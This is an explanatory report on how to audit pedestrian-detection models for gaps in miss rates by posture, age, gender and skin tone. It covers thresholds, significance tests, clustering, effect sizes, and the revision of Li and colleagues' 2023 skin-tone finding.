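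The table shows the average gap across the eight detectors, in percentage points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues publish this average only for a threshold of 0.25, and the other columns are averages of their figures for the individual detectors.

| Missed more often | Compared with | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | legs apart or bent | 2.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Straight elbows | bent elbows | 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
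| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Seen from the side | seen from the back | 2.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Left knee hidden | left knee visible | 8.1 | 23.0 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Left elbow hidden | left elbow visible | 4.5 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Nose hidden | nose visible | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| *Overall miss rate (%)* | | 6.8 | 22.5 | 30.6 | 47.5 |

Every gap is at least three times as large at 0.75 as at 0. Raising the threshold discards the boxes with the lowest scores, and more of those boxes belong to people who are harder to detect. The gaps must eventually shrink, because at a threshold so high that no box survives, the detector misses everyone in both groups and EOD is zero. ALFNet's gap between side and back views already shrinks from 10.1 points at 0.5 to 9.2 at 0.75.

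The averages hide large differences between detectors. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's overall miss rate from 7.17% to 60.62% and Cascade R-CNN's from 1.20% to 10.80%.

Small, distant figures do not explain the posture gaps. When the team scored only people taller than 110 pixels, every gap kept its direction, and the average posture gaps at the 0.25 threshold moved by at most 1.4 points.

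The gaps for hidden joints are harder to interpret. A parked car that hides a knee usually hides the ankles too, so the gap for the knee includes the effect of hiding the rest of the leg. The small gap for a hidden nose may also be misleading. TU Delft's *The ECP Dense Pose Dataset* explains that the annotations distinguish joints hidden by the person's own body from joints hidden by something else, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues combine the two. People facing away from the camera have hidden noses, and the detectors missed them least often. These easy cases probably offset some of the harder ones, in which an object covers the head.

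### Comparing detectors at one threshold

Detectors scale their confidence scores differently, so a threshold of 0.25 is strict for some and lenient for others. At 0.25, MGAN missed 41.87% of pedestrians and Cascade R-CNN missed 5.63%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that Cascade R-CNN has the smallest bias, but its comparison with ALFNet changes greatly when the two detectors miss a similar share of pedestrians overall.

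| Detector and threshold | Overall miss rate | Legs | Elbows | Side against back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet at 0.25 | 34.11% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN at 0.25 | 5.63% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| ALFNet at 0 | 7.17% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN at 0.5 | 8.14% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| YOLOv12-X at 0 | 5.52% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

At the shared threshold, ALFNet's gap for legs is nearly five times Cascade R-CNN's. When both detectors miss 7% to 8% of people overall, their gaps are almost the same. So most of Cascade R-CNN's fairness advantage seems to come from missing fewer people of every kind. Cascade R-CNN is still the better detector, because ALFNet at a threshold of 0 keeps every box it draws, and many of those boxes are probably false.

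Detectors with similar miss rates can still have different gaps between groups. YOLOv12-X at a threshold of 0 and Cascade R-CNN at 0.25 both miss about 5.5% of people, but YOLOv12-X has a much larger gap for legs and a smaller one between side and back views. A fuller comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false positives per image, as Dollár and colleagues did for overall miss rates.

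The threshold can also change which detector looks fairer. F2DNet had a smaller gap for legs than the retrained YOLOv12-S at 0.25 (2.9 points against 5.4) and a larger one at 0.75 (10.8 against 6.8). The threshold can change which group is missed more often, too. At 0.25, YOLOv12-X missed people seen from the front more often than people seen from the side, by 0.7 points. At 0.5 there was no gap, and at 0.75 it missed people seen from the side more often, by 3.4 points.

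An auditor who tries several thresholds and reports only the one with the largest or smallest gap will mislead readers. One safeguard is to choose the threshold using images outside the test set. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous currents in beach videos, fixes each model's threshold on validation data before testing. Another safeguard is to publish results at several thresholds, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did.

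The threshold should also be the same for every group. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake videos of people talking, applies one threshold to all demographic groups and finds that the differences between groups depend on the threshold chosen. An auditor could make children's and adults' miss rates equal by giving children a lower threshold, but a car could not apply it, because it would have to identify a faint figure as a child before detecting a person at all.

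### The two-proportion z-test

Suppose a detector misses both groups equally often in the long run. In any particular set of images it will still miss one group a little more than the other. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce. Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* gives the formula, which for miss rates is:

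pooled miss rate = all misses ÷ all people in both groups

standard error = √[pooled × (1 − pooled) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

z = difference in miss rates ÷ standard error

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. If the true miss rates are equal, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so auditors usually call a gap statistically significant when z falls outside that range.

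Li and colleagues used this test in their audit, which includes 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. YOLOX missed 5.21% of the lighter-skinned people (142) and 3.80% of the darker-skinned people (30). The pooled miss rate is 172 ÷ 3,513, or 4.90%, and the standard error is:

√[0.0490 × 0.9510 × (1/2,724 + 1/789)] = 0.0087, or 0.87 percentage points

Dividing the gap of 1.41 points by its standard error of 0.87 gives a z of about 1.6, which is not significant. The p-value is about 0.11, meaning that if YOLOX really missed both groups equally often, about 11% of samples would show a gap at least this large in either direction.

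RetinaNet missed 8.33% of the lighter-skinned people and 4.44% of the darker-skinned people, a gap of 3.90 points. With a pooled miss rate of 7.46%, the standard error of the gap is 1.06 points and z is about 3.7. The p-value is about 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap if the test's assumptions hold.

A non-significant result does not show that the gap is zero. A 95% confidence interval for YOLOX's gap runs from about −0.2 to 3.0 points, so the data are consistent with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the one observed. Almost three quarters of the variance in the estimated gap comes from the 789 darker-skinned people, because they are the smaller group, so labelling thousands more lighter-skinned people would narrow the interval only a little.

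*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no gap or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. Li and colleagues, for example, suggest that rain may reduce bias because three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rainy images. But the average age gap across all eight detectors was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 points without it. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only 20 children. With so few, PRNet's gap of 21.7 points was not significant.

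Testing many detectors causes the opposite problem. At the usual 5% level, an auditor who tests eight fair detectors has a sizeable chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study of perception in automated driving, uses a Holm correction to guard against this. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

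Three of the eight detectors Li and colleagues tested had significant skin-tone gaps. After a Holm correction, the gaps for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN remain significant. Cascade R-CNN's gap of 2.17 points is no longer significant, because its p-value of about 0.011 is just above the 0.0083 threshold.

### People who share an image

The z-test assumes that each pedestrian is an independent observation. OpenStax's *10.3 Comparing Two Independent Population Proportions* lists the test's conditions, which include independent random samples and at least five successes and five failures in each group. The skin-tone data easily meet the minimum counts, but independence is doubtful. People in the same image share lighting, weather and often an obstruction such as a parked van, so if the detector misses one of them, it is more likely to miss the others.

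Suppose a dataset has 100 images with two children in each and 100 images with two adults in each. The detector misses 20% of people in each group, and in every image it finds either both people or neither. Treating the 200 people in each group as independent, the z-test gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the gap in miss rates. Each group really has only 100 independent results, one per image, so the correct standard error is 5.7 points. With the smaller standard error, the z-test will produce too many significant gaps.

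The test can also be too cautious when pedestrians share an image. If each image showed one child and one adult, and the detector again found both or neither, the two miss rates would be equal in every sample. The z-test would still assume a standard error of 5.7 points with 100 images. Real street scenes can produce both effects, and their balance depends on how often members of the two groups appear together.

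The same person may also appear in more than one image. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* takes one frame every four seconds from video filmed on the move, and notes that people can recur at traffic lights and in slow traffic. The version that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used also has side-facing cameras, which may photograph some of the same people. Their 194,909 pedestrians, about 5.6 per image, therefore amount to fewer than 194,909 independent observations. People who wait at a crossing while the car also waits are probably standing with their legs together, so the group with legs together may contain the most repeats.

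Repeated sightings should matter much less for the skin-tone data because its images come from *BDD100K* (2018), which has one annotated frame from each 40-second video. Some videos come from the same drive, but the main concern is that several people can appear in the same image.

*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) gives an extreme example of how the usual calculation can fail. It considers 1,000 consecutive measurements of a vehicle's position error, each almost a copy of the one before. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.06 centimetres. Allowing for the correlation gives ±0.83 centimetres, about thirteen times as wide. Street images taken four seconds apart are much less alike, so the correction for a pedestrian audit should be far smaller.

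An auditor can allow for these connections by resampling whole images or sequences, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes. For a gap in miss rates, the steps would be:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
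2. Keep every pedestrian in the drawn scenes, and calculate both groups' miss rates and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval.

People from the same scene enter or leave each resample together, so the spread of the 2,000 gaps reflects what they have in common. Drawing single pedestrians instead would wrongly treat them as independent, as the z-test does. The resampling unit should be large enough to contain the repeats. Whole images are probably enough for the skin-tone data, but the European data need whole stretches of driving. To compare two detectors, the auditor should score both on the same resampled scenes and calculate an interval for the difference between their gaps.

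YOLOX's age gap has a z of about 21, so it would stay significant even if the true standard error were ten times as large as the test assumes. RetinaNet's skin-tone gap would lose significance if the standard error were 1.9 times as large. Clustering would have to be fairly strong to increase the standard error that much, but only resampling the images could rule that out.

### Cohen's h and gaps too small to matter

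With a very large sample, a gap can be significant on a z-test even if hardly anyone would care about it. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv12-X missed people seen from the front 0.7 percentage points more often than people seen from the side. The two groups contain about 75,000 and 61,000 people, so z is about 3 and the gap is significant at the 1% level.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a gap that does not depend on the number of people:

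h = 2 × arcsin(√MR₁) − 2 × arcsin(√MR₂)

MR₁ and MR₂ are the two miss rates as fractions, and the angles are in radians. For RetinaNet's skin-tone gap, the miss rates are 0.0833 and 0.0444, and their square roots are 0.289 and 0.211. The arcsines of those roots are 0.293 and 0.212, and twice the difference gives an h of 0.16. The 0.7-point gap for YOLOv12-X has an h of only 0.02.

The arcsine gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. A five-point rise in the miss rate has an h of 0.29 when it goes from 1% to 6%, but 0.10 when it goes from 48% to 53%. This weighting is reasonable if a move from rare to fairly common seems more important than a small change in something that already happens half the time.

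The usual guide treats an h of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe posture gaps of 0.2 or more as "medium to high", although the guide counts 0.2 as small. Their average h at a threshold of 0.25 was 0.16 for legs and 0.12 for elbows. Hidden joints produced much larger values, up to 0.88 for YOLOv12-X with a hidden knee and a threshold of 0.5.

The labels "small" and "medium" don't measure harm. YOLOv12-X's gap for legs at 0.25 has an h of 0.30, which is closer to small than to medium, but the detector misses 12 more people in every 100 who stand with their legs together. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that even small gaps matter when many cars use the same detector.

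An auditor could instead decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and test whether the real gap exceeds it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes this because auditors often want to know whether a gap is unacceptably large, which a test against zero does not show. RetinaNet's skin-tone gap is 3.90 points, with a standard error of 0.90 points calculated from each group's own miss rate. With a tolerance of 2 points, the result is (3.90 − 2) ÷ 0.90 = 2.1, above the one-sided cut-off of 1.64, so the auditor could conclude that the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the result is 1.0, which is too low to conclude that. The tolerance depends on how much extra risk to one group people are willing to accept, so statistics cannot supply it.

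### Differences against ratios

Which of two detectors ranks as fairer can depend on whether the auditor subtracts one group's miss rate from the other's or divides them, even when the threshold is fixed and chance has been ruled out.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 points | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 points | 5.2 | 0.63 |

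YOLOX has the larger difference in miss rates between children and adults, while Cascade R-CNN has the larger ratio. YOLOX misses about 30 more per 100 children than per 100 adults, and Cascade R-CNN misses about 21 more. The ratio is the miss rate for children divided by the miss rate for adults.

The difference in miss rates seems a better guide than the ratio for choosing a car's detector. Cascade R-CNN has the worse ratio, but it is safer for both children and adults. It missed 157 of the 591 children, while YOLOX missed 251. The ratio can show that engineers have nearly solved the problem for adults but left much of it unsolved for children. If an improvement halved both of Cascade R-CNN's miss rates, the difference would halve but the ratio would still be 5.2.

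The threshold affects the two measures in opposite ways. YOLOv12-X's overall miss rate, the gap and the group sizes determine its miss rate for each leg position.

| Threshold | Legs together | Legs apart or bent | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 4.6 points | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 26.3% | 14.2% | 12.1 points | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 21.7% | 14.8 points | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 60.9% | 45.2% | 15.7 points | 1.3 |

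As the threshold rises, the detector looks less fair when measured by the difference but fairer when measured by the ratio. At 0.75, the ratio is close to 1 mainly because the detector misses about half of all pedestrians.

### What a report should state

The report should give both miss rates and the number of people in each group, so that readers can calculate the difference, the ratio, h and z themselves. It should also give the confidence threshold, how the auditor chose it, and the number of false positives per image at that threshold. Reporting results at several thresholds is better still. Li and colleagues state no threshold for their miss rates, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the detectors were running at settings a car might use.

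The auditor should report a confidence interval, which is more informative than the word "significant", and state whether it comes from resampling people, images or sequences. An auditor who tested many detectors or groups should list all the tests, including those that found no significant gap.

For an invented detector, the main result might read: "We used separate images to choose a confidence threshold of 0.4, which allows 0.1 false positives per image. At that threshold, the detector missed 60 of 200 children (30%) and 100 of 1,000 adults (10%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 28 points from resampling whole driving sequences."

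## An audit of eight detectors and its revised skin-tone result

Li and colleagues audited eight pedestrian detectors for differences by age, gender and skin tone. They posted the first version of their paper in August 2023, and news outlets in several countries repeated its finding that detectors missed darker-skinned people much more often than lighter-skinned people. That gap is absent from the later versions, while the gap between children and adults is about as large as before.

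Four of the detectors detect many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four detect only pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The team downloaded pretrained versions of all eight and ran them on street images. They measured each gap between groups by equal opportunity difference, which here equals statistical parity difference, and tested it with a z-test.

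### The images and their labels

The images come from two European collections and one American one. Li and colleagues count the day and night images in EuroCity Persons separately, for a total of four datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Men / women | Adults / children | Lighter / darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 1,525 | 2,357 / 1,822 | 4,568 / 233 | – |
| EuroCity, day | 2,427 | 1,726 / 1,646 | 4,498 / 100 | – |
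| EuroCity, night | 2,126 | 1,265 / 1,318 | 4,165 / 68 | – |
| BDD100K, day and night | 2,233 | 3,457 / 2,479 | 6,293 / 190 | 2,724 / 789 |
| All | 8,311 | 8,805 / 7,265 | 19,524 / 591 | 2,724 / 789 |

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label are children, or about 3%.

Two annotators labelled age and gender independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Across the four datasets, kappa was between 0.83 and 0.93 for age and between 0.80 and 0.87 for gender. By convention, a kappa above 0.80 counts as almost perfect agreement.

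A high kappa can still leave a fair amount of doubt about the labels for a rare group. If 3% of people are children, two annotators who guessed in that proportion would agree about 94% of the time. If child and adult were the only options, a kappa of 0.85 would mean that the annotators disagreed about roughly 170 of the 20,115 people, which is a large number compared with the 591 children.

Random mistakes of this kind would tend to make the age gap look smaller than it is. YOLOX missed 251 of the 591 people labelled as children, or 42.47%. If 50 of the 591 were really adults, and YOLOX missed them at its usual rate for adults, its miss rate for the actual children would be about 45%.

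### What the labels can support, and whom they leave out

Agreement between annotators shows that they applied the labels consistently, but both might make the same mistake about a man with long hair. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled an earlier set of pictures as male or female and acknowledged that gender is neither binary nor visible in a photograph. Perceived labels are still useful for an audit because a detector also has only the person's appearance to use. They can support a claim such as "this detector misses people who look like women more often", but they provide little evidence about how it treats transgender people, for example.

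The age labels are a little vaguer. Li and colleagues' annotators judged age by physical characteristics, while Brandão defines a child as someone between birth and puberty. A tall thirteen-year-old in a coat could easily be labeled an adult under either rule.

Both teams scored only the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden figures. Li and colleagues' gender labels leave out still more people. The EuroCity night images have 4,233 age labels but 2,583 gender labels, so about 39% of the people with an age label have no gender label. In BDD100K the figure is 8%. People whose gender an annotator can't make out are probably also harder for a detector to see, and the audit's night-time comparison of men and women excludes them.

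The skin-tone labels come from Wilson and colleagues, who annotated BDD100K's training images. They showed crowd workers 4,979 bounding boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, and three workers judged each box. Each worker could choose lighter skin, darker skin, "cannot tell" or "not a person", and a label needed two votes. This left 3,513 people with a skin-tone label. The other 1,466 boxes, or 29%, got no skin-tone label because the workers disagreed, could not tell or saw no person.

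Excluding people whose skin tone crowd workers could not judge may hide the problem an auditor is looking for. If a detector misses darker-skinned people mainly in deep shadow, many of these misses would never enter the comparison, because workers would often be unable to judge skin tone there. The skin-tone result therefore applies to large figures whose skin the workers could see reasonably well.

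The skin-tone result also applies only to American streets. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in the European images because they found very few darker-skinned people in them. The data are also too sparse to show much about darker-skinned children. BDD100K has 190 labelled children, and if 22% of them had darker skin, as in Wilson and colleagues' sample, there would be about 42, many of them too small in the images for a skin-tone label.

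### The revised averages

The final version gives these averages over the eight detectors. The last column shows the smallest and largest gaps for individual detectors, in percentage points.

| Group missed more on average | Compared with | Miss rates | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | adults | 43.89% / 23.75% | 20.14 | 12.68 to 29.97 |
| Women | men | 21.52% / 20.32% | 1.19 | 0.28 to 2.04 |
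| Lighter-skinned people | darker-skinned people | 30.15% / 29.71% | 0.44 | −3.39 to 3.90 |

Li and colleagues write that the proportion of undetected children is "20.14% higher", but they mean 20.14 percentage points, which is about 85% higher in relative terms.

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The gap was also significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

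The average gap of 20.14 points between children's and adults' miss rates probably understates the problem. It is smaller than both the daytime gap (22.45 points) and the nighttime gap (25.48 points). The published percentages imply that 71 of the 591 children (12%) were in night images, compared with about 26% of the adults. Detectors miss both groups more often at night, so this difference raises the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's. If 26% of the children had also been in night images, detectors would have missed about 47% of children overall, and the gap would have been about 23 points.

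### Small boxes and the age gap

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to children's smaller size in images. Detectors generally do worse on small objects, which cover fewer pixels. They plotted the sizes of ground-truth boxes and found that undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes than detected ones, and that children tended to have smaller boxes than adults.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the simulated town, where the disadvantage for small bodies did not appear close to the car. But the plots do not show how much of the gap would remain among people of equal size. An auditor could compare children with adults whose boxes have the same height in pixels. Equal miss rates would mean that size accounts for the whole gap. If detectors still missed children more often, something else would have to contribute, such as posture or a shortage of children in the training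 images.

Box size alone does not explain how often these detectors miss people. CSP missed 37.74% of adults across the four datasets but more than 61% of the people in the skin-tone comparison, whose boxes are all large. YOLOX's miss rate fell from 12.64% to about 5%. The skin-tone comparison also differs in other ways, since about three in ten of the people in it are partly hidden and the streets are American.

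The gap would be just as dangerous even if size explained all of it. With the Los Angeles camera, a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away is about 60 pixels tall, the same as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. Comparing those two helps engineers find the cause, but the relevant comparison for safety is between a child and an adult who are both 20 metres away, because the car has the same distance to stop for each.

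### The earlier finding on children

Brandão had reported an age gap four years earlier. That audit used detection results that other researchers had published for 33 methods, on test images from INRIA, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Brandão alone labelled the 589 boxes. About 37% of the people in them were female and 7%, or only about 41, were children.

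Children had higher miss rates than adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points, or 7 for those 24. Brandão reports these gaps as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but those figures are proportions. Women had higher miss rates than men with 24 of the 33 methods, by an average of 1 point.

Brandão used a rank-sum test to check whether the methods' miss rates tended to be higher for children than for adults, and got a p-value of 0.043. The p-value for gender was 0.270. These tests treat the methods as the sample, but all 33 methods were tested on the same 41 or so children, so a few children in awkward poses could have raised every method's miss rate. Missing one more child raises a method's miss rate by about 2.4 percentage points, so the average gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children.

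Taken alone, Brandão's audit is weak evidence about children in general. It is useful because Li and colleagues found an age gap in the same direction on other images, with about fourteen times as many children and mostly newer detectors. Li and colleagues describe Brandão's methods as classic ones that rely on hand-designed features, but two of the 33 were deep neural networks. Those two had an average age gap of 11 points, the largest of any classifier type in the audit.

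The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare because the audits used different images and detectors, and because Brandão averaged miss rates over several confidence thresholds, as the benchmark does.

A detector with a larger gap in miss rates between children and adults can still be the better choice for children. In Brandão's data, the most accurate method missed children at almost twice the rate it missed adults, but it still found more of the children than the second most accurate method did.

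### Men and women by day and night

By day, the eight detectors missed 17.24% of men and 17.32% of women on average, a gap of 0.09 points before rounding. At night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, a gap of 3.37 points. All eight missed women more often than men at night, and the gap was significant for six of them.

Some of the overall gap of 1.19 points arises because a larger share of the women than of the men were in night images (about 22% versus 19%, inferred from the miss rates). If the shares had been equal, the overall gap would have been about 0.7 points.

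The gender gap at night is harder to dismiss, although many people in the night images have no gender label. Li and colleagues suggest that the gap could add to women's existing worries about going out after dark. Darkness made a much larger difference than gender, raising the miss rate by about 16 percentage points for men and 19 for women.

The audit also concludes that poor light amplifies the bias against children. This is less certain, because the night images included only 71 children. The average age gap rose by 3 points, but a miss rate of 63% measured on 71 children has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The gap also rose for only five detectors and fell for the other three.

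Li and colleagues argue that pedestrian detection can avoid the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the detectors were both more accurate and fairer by day than at night. They propose brightening dark images. But the trade-off other researchers describe comes from changing a model, such as training it to equalise two groups' error rates, whereas Li and colleagues ran the same models on easier images. Whether brightening night images would help women more than men is a separate question, which an auditor could answer by running each detector on the same images before and after editing.

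### The skin-tone result of August 2023

Li and colleagues posted the first version on 5 August 2023. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023), that version gave detection gaps of 19.62 points for age, 1.1 for gender and 7.52 for skin tone, with darker-skinned people detected less often. The gaps for age and gender are close to those in the final version.

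King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, publicised the result in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). The university reported a skin-tone gap of "just over 7.5%" and said a major cause was that the images used to train detectors show more people with light skin. The audit could not have established that cause, because the team tested finished detectors and did not train any on more balanced images. A September 2025 copy of the press release has no correction.

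Other outlets repeated the figure, including Gizmodo in *Driverless Cars Are Worse at Spotting Kids and Dark-Skinned People, Study Says*. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the study, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), links to thirteen articles and still described the study as an "AI incident" in May 2026. The monitor uses AI to generate its classifications. It labelled Business Insider's story a "hazard" and the story with the same headline in Business Insider's Dutch edition an "incident".

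The average of 7.52 points came almost entirely from YOLOX and RetinaNet. The gap averaged 0.24 points for the other six detectors, so it must have averaged about 30 for these two. The table compares the August version's results for images without rain with the revised ones. Each cell gives the miss rate for lighter-skinned people, then for darker-skinned people.

| Detector | August 2023 | Revised |
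|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% / 33.68% | 4.19% / 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% / 33.16% | 6.56% / 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% / 2.95% | 4.59% / 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% / 2.78% | 3.93% / 2.60% |
| ALFNet | 34.66% / 36.98% | 34.90% / 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% / 57.12% | 53.05% / 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% / 47.92% | 44.68% / 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% / 52.95% | 51.99% / 52.86% |

For the four pedestrian-specific detectors, no figure changed by more than 0.4 points. YOLOX's miss rate fell by 30 points for darker-skinned people but by only about 2 points for lighter-skinned people. RetinaNet's results changed in the same way.

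In the August version, Li and colleagues warned, based on these two results, that one-stage detectors discriminate particularly against darker-skinned people. YOLOX and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single step, whereas Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. In the revised results, YOLOX and RetinaNet both miss darker-skinned people less often than lighter-skinned people.

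The finding about detection at night also reversed. IoT World Today reported that the share of darker-skinned people who went undetected rose from 7.14% by day to 9.86% at night. Those figures must be the gaps in miss rate between darker- and lighter-skinned people, since in dry weather the detectors missed a third of darker-skinned people on average. In the revised results, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 0.15 percentage points during the day and 3.16 at night. The night figure is based on only 119 darker-skinned people.

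### What changed between the versions

*Unveiling the Blind Spots*, the version from later in 2023, already had the new skin-tone figures. Li and colleagues presented the revised paper at the software engineering conference FSE in June 2025.

The later versions list different backbones, the networks that extract the image features the rest of the detector uses to find objects. According to the final version, the team used the most accurate model available for each general-purpose detector in MMDetection, an open-source collection. Its table of detectors names a backbone for RetinaNet but leaves the entry for YOLOX blank.

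The final version doesn't mention the 7.52-point result or explain the change. The new backbones may be the reason, but a better model would normally help both groups, and here nearly all the improvement was in one group. It is also odd that two different detectors had almost the same miss rate for darker-skinned people in the August version, while Faster R-CNN missed hardly any of the same people.

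The sets of people also changed slightly, but not enough to explain the different results. In rainy images, the percentages imply that YOLOX missed 23 of 38 darker-skinned people in the August version and 5 of 37 in the revised one, a much larger drop than removing one person could cause.

Each version links to a public package of code and data. To look for the cause, a reader could run the August models on the 789 darker-skinned people and check the boxes around those the detectors supposedly missed.

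For now, the revised figures seem more believable, though earlier work on BDD100K only partly supports them. In their main text, Wilson and colleagues report that average precision was consistently higher for lighter-skinned people, by 4 to 10 points. In Li and colleagues' revised results, the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average. Average precision and miss rates measure different things, but a gap of about 30 points in two of those four detectors would be even harder to reconcile with the earlier test than a small gap in the other direction.

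The age result held up under the same revision. In images without rain, YOLOX's miss rate fell from 28.30% to 10.45% for adults and from 52.72% to 39.95% for children, so the gap between them grew from 24.42 to 29.50 percentage points.

### How gaps cancel in the average of 0.44 points

The revised average for skin tone also needs some care, because detectors with opposite gaps cancel each other out.

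| Detectors | Lighter-skinned people missed | Darker-skinned people missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose | 6.2% | 3.6% | +2.5 |
| Four pedestrian-specific | 54.1% | 55.8% | −1.6 |
| All eight | 30.15% | 29.71% | +0.44 |

RetinaNet missed lighter-skinned people 3.90 points more often, and CSP missed darker-skinned people 3.39 points more often. The average absolute gap across the eight detectors is 2.13 points, almost five times the published average. An auditor who tested only the general-purpose detectors would have reported that lighter-skinned people were worse off, while one who tested only the pedestrian-specific detectors would have reported the opposite.

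Some of those 2.13 points are noise, because with 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, eight detectors with no real gap would still show absolute gaps averaging about 1.2 points. The three detectors with significant gaps all missed lighter-skinned people more often. CSP's gap was not significant, because a miss rate near 60% varies more from sample to sample than one near 5%.

The overall miss rate of about 30% is just as unrepresentative. Four detectors missed less than 9% of pedestrians in each skin-tone group, and the other four missed more than 42%. A car runs one detector, or perhaps a few together, so an opposite bias in another car's detector doesn't help its passengers or the people in front of it. The averages for age and gender are safer summaries, because for each attribute the overall gap has the same sign in all eight detectors.

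### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the audit. Khoshkdahan and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they tested four of the same detectors (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and a version of Cascade R-CNN) on EuroCity images, but they compared postures and viewing angles and did not label skin tone.

Research using FACET and FHIBE produced opposite results on skin tone. Neither collection contains photographs taken from a car, so these results cannot establish how these eight detectors perform on darker-skinned people on the road.
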